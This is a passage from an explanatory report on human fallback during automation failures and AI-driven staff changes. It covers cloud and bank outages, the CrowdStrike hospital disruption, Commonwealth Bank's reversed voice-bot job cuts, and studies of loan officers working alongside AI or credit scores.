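- a cap on how much capacity the health tests can withdraw at once, which amounts to a stop rule;
- a test of the recovery process that had collapsed under its own queue;
- limits on incoming work that tighten as the queue grows.

The last two changes deal with recovery, which accounted for most of the lost time. AWS did not explain how it would keep the DNS records up to date while the automation was off.

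A long record of reliability makes an outage like this hard to prepare for. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who puts availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the year and 22 hours in five years, so this outage may account for nearly two-thirds of the five-year total. Siewko cites these figures as a reason not to overreact. With so little downtime, an engineer could also have worked at a bank for several years without having to run its systems through a long cloud failure.

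### JPMorgan Chase, November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank by assets, began to report missing balances, failed log-ins and stuck transfers. *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026) reproduces the bank's statement, which blamed a bug in "on-premise hardware systems", meaning the bank's own equipment rather than a rented cloud. Reports on Downdetector, a website where users log faults, peaked at nearly 5,000 at around 2 p.m. in New York, and about half concerned balances and transactions. The peak shows when the trouble was worst but not how many people it affected, because most bank customers never visit such a site.

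Chase said that customers still had access to their accounts and funds, but some customers posted that they could not use their cash cards or complete transactions in a branch. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) also mentions customers who had trouble withdrawing money. Chase and these customers may both be right, if the money was safe and most transactions were only slow. The branch reports matter for human backup because a teller who needs the central system to see a balance can't do much more than the app can.

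The delays reached other banks because an ordinary transfer needs both the sender's and the recipient's bank to respond. A Wells Fargo customer paying a Chase customer, for example, had to wait for Chase. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) found that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services. U.S. Bank warned of delays to payments through Zelle, a transfer network jointly owned by large American banks, and Zelle's operator said the network itself was working. Staff at these banks could explain the delay to customers but could not end it.

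Chase called the problem "not a systemic issue", and the disruption does seem to have been limited to payments involving Chase. It was also short, and Chase had restored normal operations by Monday evening, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* (2026). But whether the problem was confined to Chase would have made little difference to a customer trying to pay rent that afternoon.

### Did AI-driven patching cause the bank faults?

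In the same two weeks as the bank problems, Microsoft's email and office tools failed, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network. The timing led people to look for a common cause.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. Chase told the Associated Press that its problem was an isolated incident connected only to a bug (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*).

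A week later Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, gave a broader explanation, attributing the recent banking glitches to real-time patching for AI cybersecurity (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Patches are software changes that close security holes. AI models had begun to find such holes in large numbers, and banks were hurrying to close them before attackers, who have similar models, could exploit the holes.

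Others had already given much the same account. In Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA failure and the "banking outages". Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame.

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back online after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The evidence is weaker for Chase, because Moynihan runs a different bank and Chase has publicly described only a bug, which could have come from a security patch or any other change. Chase has not released a step-by-step account like Amazon's. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was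 AI*, goes further than the article itself. According to the article, AI found the flaws, and the updates meant to fix them broke the systems.

The official denials and the patching explanation can both be true. Two organisations that hurry to patch the same flaw may both cause outages in their own systems on the same day, with no attacker and no connection between their networks. The outages would share a cause without being linked in the government's sense.

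Installing more patches raises the risk of an outage even if staff handle each one as carefully as before. Suppose one patch in a thousand causes an outage. A bank that installs 50 patches a month then has about a 5% chance of at least one outage that month, and a bank that installs 1,000 has a 63% chance. Staff are also likely to take less care with each patch as the number grows. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. That person is a human in the loop who lacks the information to judge the decision, much as the Robodebt staff lacked the time.

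Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws found by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, so a shortage of people is not the whole explanation, at least there. These workers may all be changing systems that depend on each other, and somebody has to know how the changes interact.

Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. He therefore does not regard the outages as a failure. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then decline. The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers usually announce a bridge closure and mark a detour, whereas Chase's customers got a message asking them to try again later.

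### CrowdStrike and the hospitals, July 2024

The hospital outage of 19 July 2024 remains the best-measured example of computers failing in many hospitals at once. That day, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon protection software. The update contained data about threats to look for, and it called for 21 input values where the program supplied 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's automated check had let the file through.

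The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to go to these machines, start them in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on servers that were also down.

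Tully and colleagues measured the effect on American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025. They used scans of hospitals' internet-facing services to compare which ones responded before, during and after the faulty update. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) lost at least one service.

The researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 lost services was for. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, such as access to health records, stored scans and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported hospital operations, including staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. More than half remained unclassified. Most services returned within about six hours, but some took longer than two days.

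An outside scan misses computers with no public address, such as one at a nurse's station, so the true disruption inside hospitals may have been wider. It can also count a service that failed for some other reason. CrowdStrike criticized the study on this point, saying that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software, and noting that Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. The timing makes the update the likely cause of most of the outages, but the study can't prove this for any one hospital. It also did not measure whether patients were harmed.

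### How a ward works on paper

Hospitals have planned for computer failure for as long as they have had electronic records, partly because they also take the records offline for maintenance. The US government's *Contingency Planning* guide, part of a series on using electronic records safely, advises hospitals to keep a read-only copy of the records and enough paper forms to care for inpatients for at least eight hours.

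When the computers fail, a nurse opens the read-only copy of the records or a recent printout to find each patient's medicines, allergies and latest results. Staff then write observations on a paper chart, doses on a medication sheet, and orders on forms that somebody carries to the pharmacy or laboratory. The laboratory telephones urgent results, and the person who takes the call reads them back. A whiteboard shows who is in which bed. Once the computers return, staff type in the paper records and check that each sheet goes into the right patient's record.

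All this is slower and removes some protections. The computer no longer warns a doctor that two drugs interact, so a pharmacist has to notice. A handwritten label can end up on the wrong blood sample. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports about such downtime and found that problems most often involved laboratory orders and results. In nearly half of the reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one. Safety reports over-represent failures, so that share does not describe a typical outage, but it suggests that paper forms are of limited use to staff who have not practised with them.

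Hospitals also make time for the slower work by postponing less urgent care. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments and kept its emergency departments open. This left staff time to review the sickest patients, but it created a backlog of postponed care.

### Who could take over

| | Amazon's cloud | JPMorgan Chase | Hospitals |
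|---|---|---|---|
| Who repaired the system | AWS engineers | Chase's technical staff | Technicians, often one computer at a time |
| Who could keep the service going | Customers with copies in another region | Branch staff, to a limited extent | Nurses, doctors and pharmacists |
| How fast | 2 hours 37 minutes for the address, over 14 hours for the rest | Repaired by the same evening | Paper could start within minutes; repairs took hours to days |
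| With what tools | Manual DNS repair, restarts, limits on incoming work | Chase has not disclosed them | Forms, printouts, telephones, whiteboards |

Ward staff were best able to work without their computers, even though theirs took the longest to repair, because a nurse can take a patient's pulse and ask about chest pain without any software. A customer's bank balance exists only as a record, so a teller cannot check it when the system is down. A teller who pays out anyway may be lending the bank's money to a customer whose account is empty.

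Banks can accept that risk in small amounts. Card networks already use a similar method, called stand-in processing. When a customer's bank does not respond, the network approves or refuses the purchase under limits the bank set in advance. This fallback is automatic, which suits a service with too many payments for people to handle. A branch could do the same by hand, for example by letting tellers pay known customers up to $200 against a signature and a printed list of recent balances. The list would have to be printed before the outage, and tellers would need permission to use it without approval from a system that was down.

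## Two firms that removed staff and brought them back

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI system had made them unnecessary. It withdrew the cuts the following month. A small-business lender in China let AI decide every loan application for about two and a half years before it hired loan officers again in 2023.

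The bank brought staff back after misjudging how much work they still had, and the Chinese lender did so after facing a new limit on interest rates and stronger competition. Neither firm is known to have brought staff back because its AI broke down.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The "voice bot" answered calls to the bank's customer enquiries line from June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when necessary. The bank said automating simple queries would let its staff concentrate on complex ones.

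In late July the bank said it no longer needed 45 roles in the unit that took these calls, because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The Cootamundra Herald counted 90 job cuts at the bank, including these 45.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, disputed the bank's figures. In its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members call the claim of falling calls "an outright lie" and say that calls were rising, with managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

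On 21 August the bank admitted an error. It told Information Age that its first assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and said it would review its internal processes. The union said the 45 could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

In that statement, the bank admitted a mistake about staffing but did not mention call numbers, overtime or how well the bot worked. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Australian Financial Review, summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), reported that the bank had conceded workloads had increased. Without the bank's call records, outsiders cannot tell how large the increase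 was or whether customers waited longer.

### Why 2,000 fewer calls might not free 45 people

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot may have dealt with 2,000 calls a week while customers made even more calls about other things. For example, Commonwealth Bank sends an average of 40,355 fraud warnings a day through its app, according to its *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025). If one warning in a hundred led to a phone call, the warnings alone would add about 2,800 calls a week.

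Even if the bank's figure is accurate, it looks too small to justify the cuts. The bank counts a full-time job as 38 hours a week, so 45 full-time jobs provide 1,710 hours a week. The 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each took about 51 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts or expected the bot to take over more calls later.

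Counting calls can also exaggerate the saving, because a bot takes the easy ones. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week, half lasting 4 minutes and half 16. A bot that takes 2,000 of the short calls reduces the number staff handle by 20%, but their talking time by only 8%. Bainbridge had described the same division of work in industrial plants.

The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. But even a small cut can cause a queue that keeps growing, as in the example of the hypothetical bank with blocked payments. If managers really were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, Commonwealth Bank had no spare capacity to cut.

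Phone staff reported the problem within weeks, so the bank could still offer the 45 workers their jobs back. It lost some of their experience anyway, because Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's responses, chose not to return.

### AI and staffing at the bank since

The bank continued to expand its use of AI. In its December 2025 report, it said some roles would change or disappear over time and that it would consult affected employees. It also described its chatbot, Ceba, which can help customers with more than 200 tasks and connect them to a person.

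By July 2026 the bank had introduced a new customer service platform built with Microsoft. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the platform handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and messaging. A central AI agent sends each enquiry to another AI system or a human specialist. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, the bank said about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure does not measure how many customers accepted a wrong answer.

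In Commonwealth Bank's *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation*, a representative says the bank also tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels if they would rather not. How useful this is depends partly on how many staff are available to take the calls.

The bank made larger job cuts elsewhere. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 early in the year, 176 in July and more than 172 in September, most of them in technology. The union put the year's total at more than 1,000. The bank said more than 500 of the people whose roles it had cut had moved to other jobs at the bank. In February it had announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to help employees retrain and change roles (Commonwealth Bank, 2026). Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May that "pretending every role can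 be preserved would not be fair either" (quoted in HRD, *CBA chief Matt Comyn warns against 'false reassurance' on AI job losses*).

These totals do not measure how much human backup the bank has lost. The union attributed some earlier cuts to offshoring, in which people in another country still do the work. The bank denied that it was replacing the July roles with similar ones in India. But technology staff also repair systems when they fail, so cuts outside the call centre can weaken the backup too.

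The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called the heads of Australia's four largest banks to hearings in November. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, had already criticised National Australia Bank for deep cuts to its technology, risk and compliance teams.

### The Chinese lender's return to loan officers

The evidence from the Chinese lender is much more detailed because researchers obtained its individual loan records. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a licensed company in Zhejiang province that lends to small business owners, who typically seek several hundred thousand yuan.

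From 2016 to 2020, loan officers decided applications using financial records and soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data, such as family support or reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application without human intervention. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

The lender brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%. Until then the AI could approve a risky borrower at a rate high enough to cover the risk. To see why a cap matters, suppose that a borrower either repays a one-year loan with interest or pays nothing, and ignore the lender's own costs. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the lender breaks even at an interest rate of

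1 ÷ *p* − 1.

For a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying, the break-even rate is 25%, just above the cap, so the lender has to refuse. If an interview justifies raising the estimate to 85%, the break-even rate falls below 18% and the loan becomes possible. Competition added to the pressure, because the lender had to seek customers among a wider range of small businesses, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

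The experienced loan officers the company hired in 2023 came from other financial institutions and were not the people who had decided its loans before 2021. The company could hire them because those institutions had continued to employ loan officers. If every lender had automated at the same time, experienced officers would have been harder to find. Bainbridge feared a similar shortage in industrial plants.

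An application now goes through four steps:

1. The applicant applies through an app, a website or a branch. A customer officer, who works on the sales side, helps with the form and collects information about the applicant and the business.
2. The AI combines this with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal.
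3. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who holds an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer. This usually lasts about 30 minutes.
4. The loan officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, then writes down the reasons and any new information from the meeting.

Unlike the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, these officers override the AI freely. It had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study that officers approved. The data leave out the applications they refused, so 61% is not the override rate for all applications.

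### How much the officers added

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024. For each loan they calculated the lender's profit, which is the present value of the repayments and any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. They then estimated the profit the same loan would have made on the AI's terms. The officer's contribution, as a percentage, is

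100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount borrowed.

In one case the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower borrowed 100,000. The loan made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that with half the limit the customer would have borrowed half as much, and estimated a profit of 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms. The officer's contribution was therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

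Officers were generally more generous than the AI:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The average profit was 1,044 yuan (about $145) higher on the officers' terms, a gain of almost 9%. The calculation doesn't subtract the officers' pay, so it is unclear whether they paid for themselves. The extra profit has to cover the half-hour meeting, the rest of the officer's work, and the time spent on applicants who got no loan.

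The officer's contribution also varied widely between loans. When every loan was given equal weight, it averaged only 0.21% of the amount borrowed, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Officers made the loan less profitable in about 43% of cases, and their worst decisions cost more than their best ones gained.

Much of the measured gain came from lending more. A higher limit adds much less if customers would have borrowed the same amount under a lower one. Chen and colleagues consider that unlikely, because customers with higher limits did borrow more. When they recalculated the contributions on that assumption, most of the patterns remained but were considerably weaker.

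### When officers helped and when they did harm

The researchers compared loans with and without certain features to find out what made the difference. They identified most of the soft information from the officers' written comments using a language model trained on 2,000 comments research assistants had classified by hand. The table shows the difference in the officer's contribution per 100,000 yuan borrowed.

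| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Officer wrote an unusually long comment | 25% | +366 |
| An existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +219 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +215 |
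| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −233 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | 5% | −385 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −481 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote province | 13% | −596 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −998 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 |

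The comments include details that officers learned by talking to borrowers. One borrower's debts had grown because of work on the family home, and that work was now complete. Another borrower had two daughters with little debt who were willing to support the business. A model given only the accounts might have classified the first borrower as being in growing difficulty and missed the second's likely source of help.

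Personal ties made lending decisions worse, apparently because officers favoured borrowers from their home province. Any extra knowledge they had of those borrowers did not make up for this. Remote provinces were also a problem because loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they don't misrepresent applications, and long journeys discourage visits. The company had also put up a large screen showing each officer's approvals in real time, which gave officers who fell behind a reason to approve weak applications.

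The evidence that distrust of the algorithm harmed decisions is less direct. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", but the study did not measure attitudes. It used loans to people who had also borrowed elsewhere, and requests for documents that the AI had already processed, as proxies for distrust. Borrowers with several loans are complicated cases where the AI has an advantage because it handles the data better, so officers may have done badly on them without distrusting it. A careful reviewer might also ask for the documents to avoid automation bias. The apparent harm from these requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took all the other features into account.

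Fatigue is a simpler explanation for the weaker results at peak hours, from 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. Officers may not give every applicant equal attention even if each meeting lasts half an hour, so a lender also has to consider how many meetings an officer holds in a row.

### The pay rule of July 2024

At first the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. From 1 July 2024 it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and to the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

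Soft information then became more useful. The gain associated with family support rose from 204 to 787 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, while the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province fell from 1,569 to 306. An officer who is held responsible for defaults has more reason to check whether a borrower's family will help, and less reason to favour someone from their own province.

Other problems grew worse. The loss at peak hours rose from almost nothing to 603 yuan, and the loss on borrowers with other loans rose from 1,324 to 1,718. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers found decisions more tiring when quality counted, and that they relied less on the AI. Falling behind colleagues also became more costly, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals.

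The pay rule may not have caused all of these changes. At about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that recruited borrowers. The two had shared a manager, so the separation could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. The new rule applied to the whole company, so the researchers had no officers still under the old rule for comparison.

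### Limits of the study

The study cannot show whether bringing officers back made the company more profitable than it was under AI alone. The data begin in 2024, when the interest cap was already in force and the company was seeking different customers. They also cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of applicants it had refused. The researchers argue that this does not affect their comparison, because officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved, so both had turned down most of the missing applicants. But nobody can check how many of those applicants would have repaid.

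The estimate of the AI's profit is also weak. For each loan the AI would have refused, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this person would have repaid in the same pattern as the actual borrower. This understates the AI's profit when the AI would have refused people who later failed to pay. When the researchers left out every loan with a payment at least ten days late, about 16% of the total, the main patterns mostly held, but some of the soft-information results were no longer statistically significant.

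Late payment rarely caused the company a lasting loss, because it usually recovered at least the principal. China has no general personal bankruptcy law, and the company's collectors could pressure borrowers by visiting them and contacting their relatives, acquaintances or business associates. A loan that made money for the lender may therefore have been a disaster for the borrower. If an officer records that the borrower's family will help and misjudges the loan, the family may end up repaying it.

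### Machines against loan officers

Chen and colleagues describe two studies by other researchers that compared machines with people directly, and the machines did better in both. In one, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), Liu used data from another Chinese small-business lender and found that a machine-learning model outperformed the lender's loan officers. The officers used fewer pieces of financial data, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

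Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found a similar result for car loans in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). The human underwriters had more trouble with complex applications. They also had an incentive to price loans too low, because that helped them win customers. Training might help with the first problem, but even an expert would face the second.

These findings are consistent with the positive average at the Zhejiang lender. A model can be better than an officer at using 20,000 variables, while the officer can still learn something in an interview that none of those variables contains. Liu and Jansen's team asked whether the model or the officer should make the decision when a lender can have only one, while Chen and colleagues asked what an officer adds to a recommendation the lender already has.

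Costello, Down and Mehta studied the second question in a field experiment, published as *Machine + Man* (2020), with companies that sell goods on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later. All the companies received recommendations from the same automated system, but the researchers gave half of them more freedom to depart from its advice. On average, the companies with more freedom reduced their credit risk further. The benefit was greatest when the buyers were privately owned and had no social media accounts, so the system probably had less information about them.

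The experiment varied how much discretion people had, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of loans that officers chose to approve. Trade credit is a narrower decision, though, because it is short-term and carries no explicit interest rate. The experiment also left people in charge throughout. A randomised trial at an African microfinance lender tested removing them and relying on a score.

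## Microfinance: a randomized trial of replacing loan officers with a credit score

The African bank in the trial made loans of about $600 to people running very small businesses. Few such borrowers have tax records or proper accounts, so a loan officer has to work out what each applicant earns and owes.

### How a microlender decides

*Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen, 2017) describes the bank's old procedure, which is standard in much of microfinance. The loan officer visits and inspects the business, and works out with the applicant what the business and the household earn and spend each month. Together they draw up a rough balance sheet listing cash, assets such as a vehicle, and debts to other lenders. The officer uses these figures to calculate a few ratios, most importantly the share of earnings that the repayments would take up.

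The decision is then made by a credit committee of the officer who made the visit, other officers and, if the loan is large enough, a branch or regional manager. Soft information enters at both stages, because the visiting officer's opinion of the applicant can influence both the figures and the committee's discussion.

All this is expensive for a small loan, because visiting someone who wants $50 costs nearly as much as visiting someone who wants $2,000. Gietzen cites an estimate that operating costs at African microfinance banks and small-business lenders average about 19% of the amount lent. Borrowers pay for this through interest, which averaged about 64% a year at this bank.

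### Green, orange and red

Gietzen sorted the bank's 28 branches by late payments and lending volume, then randomly chose half to use a credit score from May to the end of August 2015. Those branches received 14,008 applications in those four months, and the others, which kept the old procedure, received 12,495. In September the bank extended the score to every branch.

The score ran from 0 to 800 and came entirely from a credit bureau, a shared register of people's borrowing. The bureau's operator had built the model by checking statistically which records had predicted past defaults. This was conventional credit scoring, a technique that dates from the 1950s, and Gietzen does not describe it as AI. The system sorted applications into three bands:

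- **Green** meant accept. About 65% of applications scored high enough.
- **Red** meant reject, and covered about 15%. The score was too low, or the applicant had broken a fixed rule, for example by being in default at another lender.
- **Orange** covered the remaining 20% or so, including first-time borrowers about whom the bureau knew too little. These applicants went through the old procedure, visit and committee included.

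Even green and red were only recommendations. Officers and managers could override them if management signed off, an option the bank had added in case the system made faulty decisions. Staff still settled the amount, term and interest rate. The trial therefore replaced much of the officers' screening work but left the officers in place.

### Late payments and refusals

At the scoring branches, 24.8% of accepted borrowers were more than 30 days late with a payment at some point, compared with 21.6% at the other branches. After adjusting for each branch's distance from headquarters and its local competition, Gietzen estimated the difference at 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the score had not made the loans significantly worse.

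That is weaker than showing that the score did no harm. Gietzen's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points better to 9 points worse. The trial covered thousands of loans but only 28 branches, and borrowers at the same branch share a local economy. The usual correction divides the number of loans by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of loans per branch and *ρ* the correlation between borrowers at the same branch. With about 870 loans per branch and a correlation of 3%, which Gietzen estimated from earlier data and considered low, the divisor is about 27. The 24,427 loans then carry roughly as much information as 900 unrelated ones.

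The score probably didn't cause all of the gap. The scoring branches already had slightly more late payers before the trial. After the trial, when every branch used the score, the gap between the two groups doubled to 6.4 points. Gietzen attributes the general rise in late payments at that time to a shift towards longer loans. The scoring branches had also used the score for longer, which might explain part of the wider gap, but repayment improved again on loans granted after January, when the bank was still using the same system.

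The score had a much clearer effect on refusals. Scoring branches were about 6 percentage points more likely to turn down an applicant, and the difference largely disappeared once the other branches adopted the score. Among applications the system rated green or red, the scoring branches refused 10.4% and the others 4.1%.

### How often officers overruled the score

The system also calculated a recommendation for every application at the other branches, but nobody there saw it. This makes it possible to compare what staff did with and without the advice.

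| | Scoring branches | Other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Red applications | 1,735 | 1,728 |
| Red applications that staff accepted | 1,096 (63%) | 1,533 (89%) |
| Share of those borrowers ever more than 30 days late | 27.10% | 27.27% |
| Green applications | 9,082 | 8,153 |
| Green applications that staff refused | 488 (5%) | 213 (3%) |

Officers at the scoring branches overruled almost two-thirds of the red recommendations. Many of these overrides corrected a data fault that wrongly showed applicants as still owing the bank money. In most of these cases, the officer could verify that the applicant had repaid the old loan. Gietzen does not say how many people the fault affected, but without overrides the bank would have refused them all for the same false reason.

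Other overrides had less to do with accuracy. Some officers told interviewers that they did not trust the computer. Their pay also depended partly on how much they lent, so each refusal could cost them money.

The accepted red applicants were about 5 percentage points more likely to pay late than the accepted green ones, so the score was informative. Yet 73% of the accepted red applicants were never more than 30 days late. Officers at the scoring branches refused more red applicants than officers elsewhere did, but the red applicants they accepted repaid no better than those accepted elsewhere, which suggests that the officers were not singling out the worst risks. Unlike the researchers at the Chinese lender, Gietzen did not estimate whether the overrides made money.

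### Did the bank save money?

Gietzen calculated that scoring was profitable for most of the bank's loans, assuming it cut operating costs by 10%. He had to assume a figure because the bank had no measure of the saving, and he considered 10% highly conservative. The table applies his method to a $600 loan on which the bank would earn 7% more than from investing the money elsewhere.

| | Effect per loan |
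|---|---|
| 10% saving on operating costs of about $155 | +$15.50 |
| Profit lost through extra refusals (6% × 7% × $600) | −$2.50 |
| Fee for the score, including scores for refused applicants | −$2.30 |
| Gain | about $10.70 |

By the same method, scoring breaks even on loans of just under $100 and loses money on very large ones, because turning down a large loan to someone who would repay it costs the lender more than a loan officer's visit.

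The calculation also assumes that defaults did not rise. If the 3.2-point gap in late payment were a real effect of scoring, and the bank lost 60% of each additional late loan, the $10.70 would disappear. Many late borrowers eventually pay, so the true loss would probably be smaller. The assumed saving is also uncertain, because officers often spent as long as before on green applications, especially when they doubted the recommendation. Most of the time saved came from quick refusals.

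### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

Refusals rose by 6 points at the scoring branches, which therefore turned away roughly 830 people whom the old procedure would have accepted. If those people resembled the red applicants whom officers accepted, about 600 would never have been more than 30 days late.

Refusing an applicant a $600 loan loses the bank only about $42, at the 7% profit rate. The applicant may lose the stock or equipment that the loan would have paid for, or have to borrow from a more expensive lender. The bank counts its defaults every month but has no figure for these losses, so a manager who adjusts the cut-offs will tend to set them too strictly.

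Studies disagree about how much being refused a loan hurts applicants. *Expanding Credit Access* (2007) describes a South African experiment in which wider access to consumer loans improved borrowers' welfare and earned the lender a profit. In a later experiment in Manila, Karlan and Zinman had a lender approve some borderline applicants at random. The Center for Global Development (2009) concluded from the available evidence that microcredit there had mostly not worked. The South African borrowers mostly had payslips, so neither result applies directly to African shopkeepers paying 64% interest.

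A refusal can also affect an applicant's chances with other lenders, because the credit bureau in Gietzen's trial recorded rejected applications. If a scoring model lowers scores for past rejections, one bank's mistaken refusal reduces the applicant's score at the next bank. Gietzen does not list the records his model used, so it is only possible that errors cascaded this way at the bank in his trial.

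### What four months could not test

The officers who caught the false debts had visited businesses and sat on credit committees before the trial, and they still did so for orange applications. Four months was too short for them to lose the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. A bank that had dismissed most of its officers, or hired new ones who had only worked from scores, might have caught fewer errors.

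Gietzen reports no flood or currency crisis during the trial. Such an event would be a hard test for a score based on past repayments, because a trader who loses her stock in a flood keeps a good score until she misses a payment. The system could wrongly rate every trader on the same riverbank green, while an officer who visited would see the empty shelves.

A milder change did follow in the months after the trial. More first-time borrowers applied, and the share of applications at the original scoring branches that were scored neither green nor red rose from 23% to 35%. The bank therefore needed its officers more after automating than during the trial. The bank also began making larger loans, and accepted red applicants were no longer significantly more likely than green ones to pay late. Gietzen suggests that the model may have worked less well for larger loans than for the very small ones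 it was built for.

### Microfinance since the trial

A lender can also give the score to its loan committee instead of using it to replace the committee's work. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this in a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian lender. According to NextBillion's *Scoring for Access*, the committees received the score as one more piece of information and could approve an application, reject it or refer it to a regional manager. They became more productive and needed their managers less, and lending became more profitable. Committee members also worked harder when they merely expected a score, rather than showing automation complacency, perhaps because the score would expose a careless decision.

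More recent projects have focused on repeat loans, for which the lender already has a payment history. *Building Value in Microfinance Through Digitization* (Flaming, Jeník and colleagues, 2023) describes five pilots run with CGAP, a financial inclusion organisation based at the World Bank. Software scored existing customers, and each lender offered automatic renewals to between 1% and 19% of them, chosen from those with the best records. Loan officers could stop a renewal the software had approved if they knew the customer was struggling, whereas officers in Gietzen's trial mostly used overrides to approve people who would otherwise have been refused.

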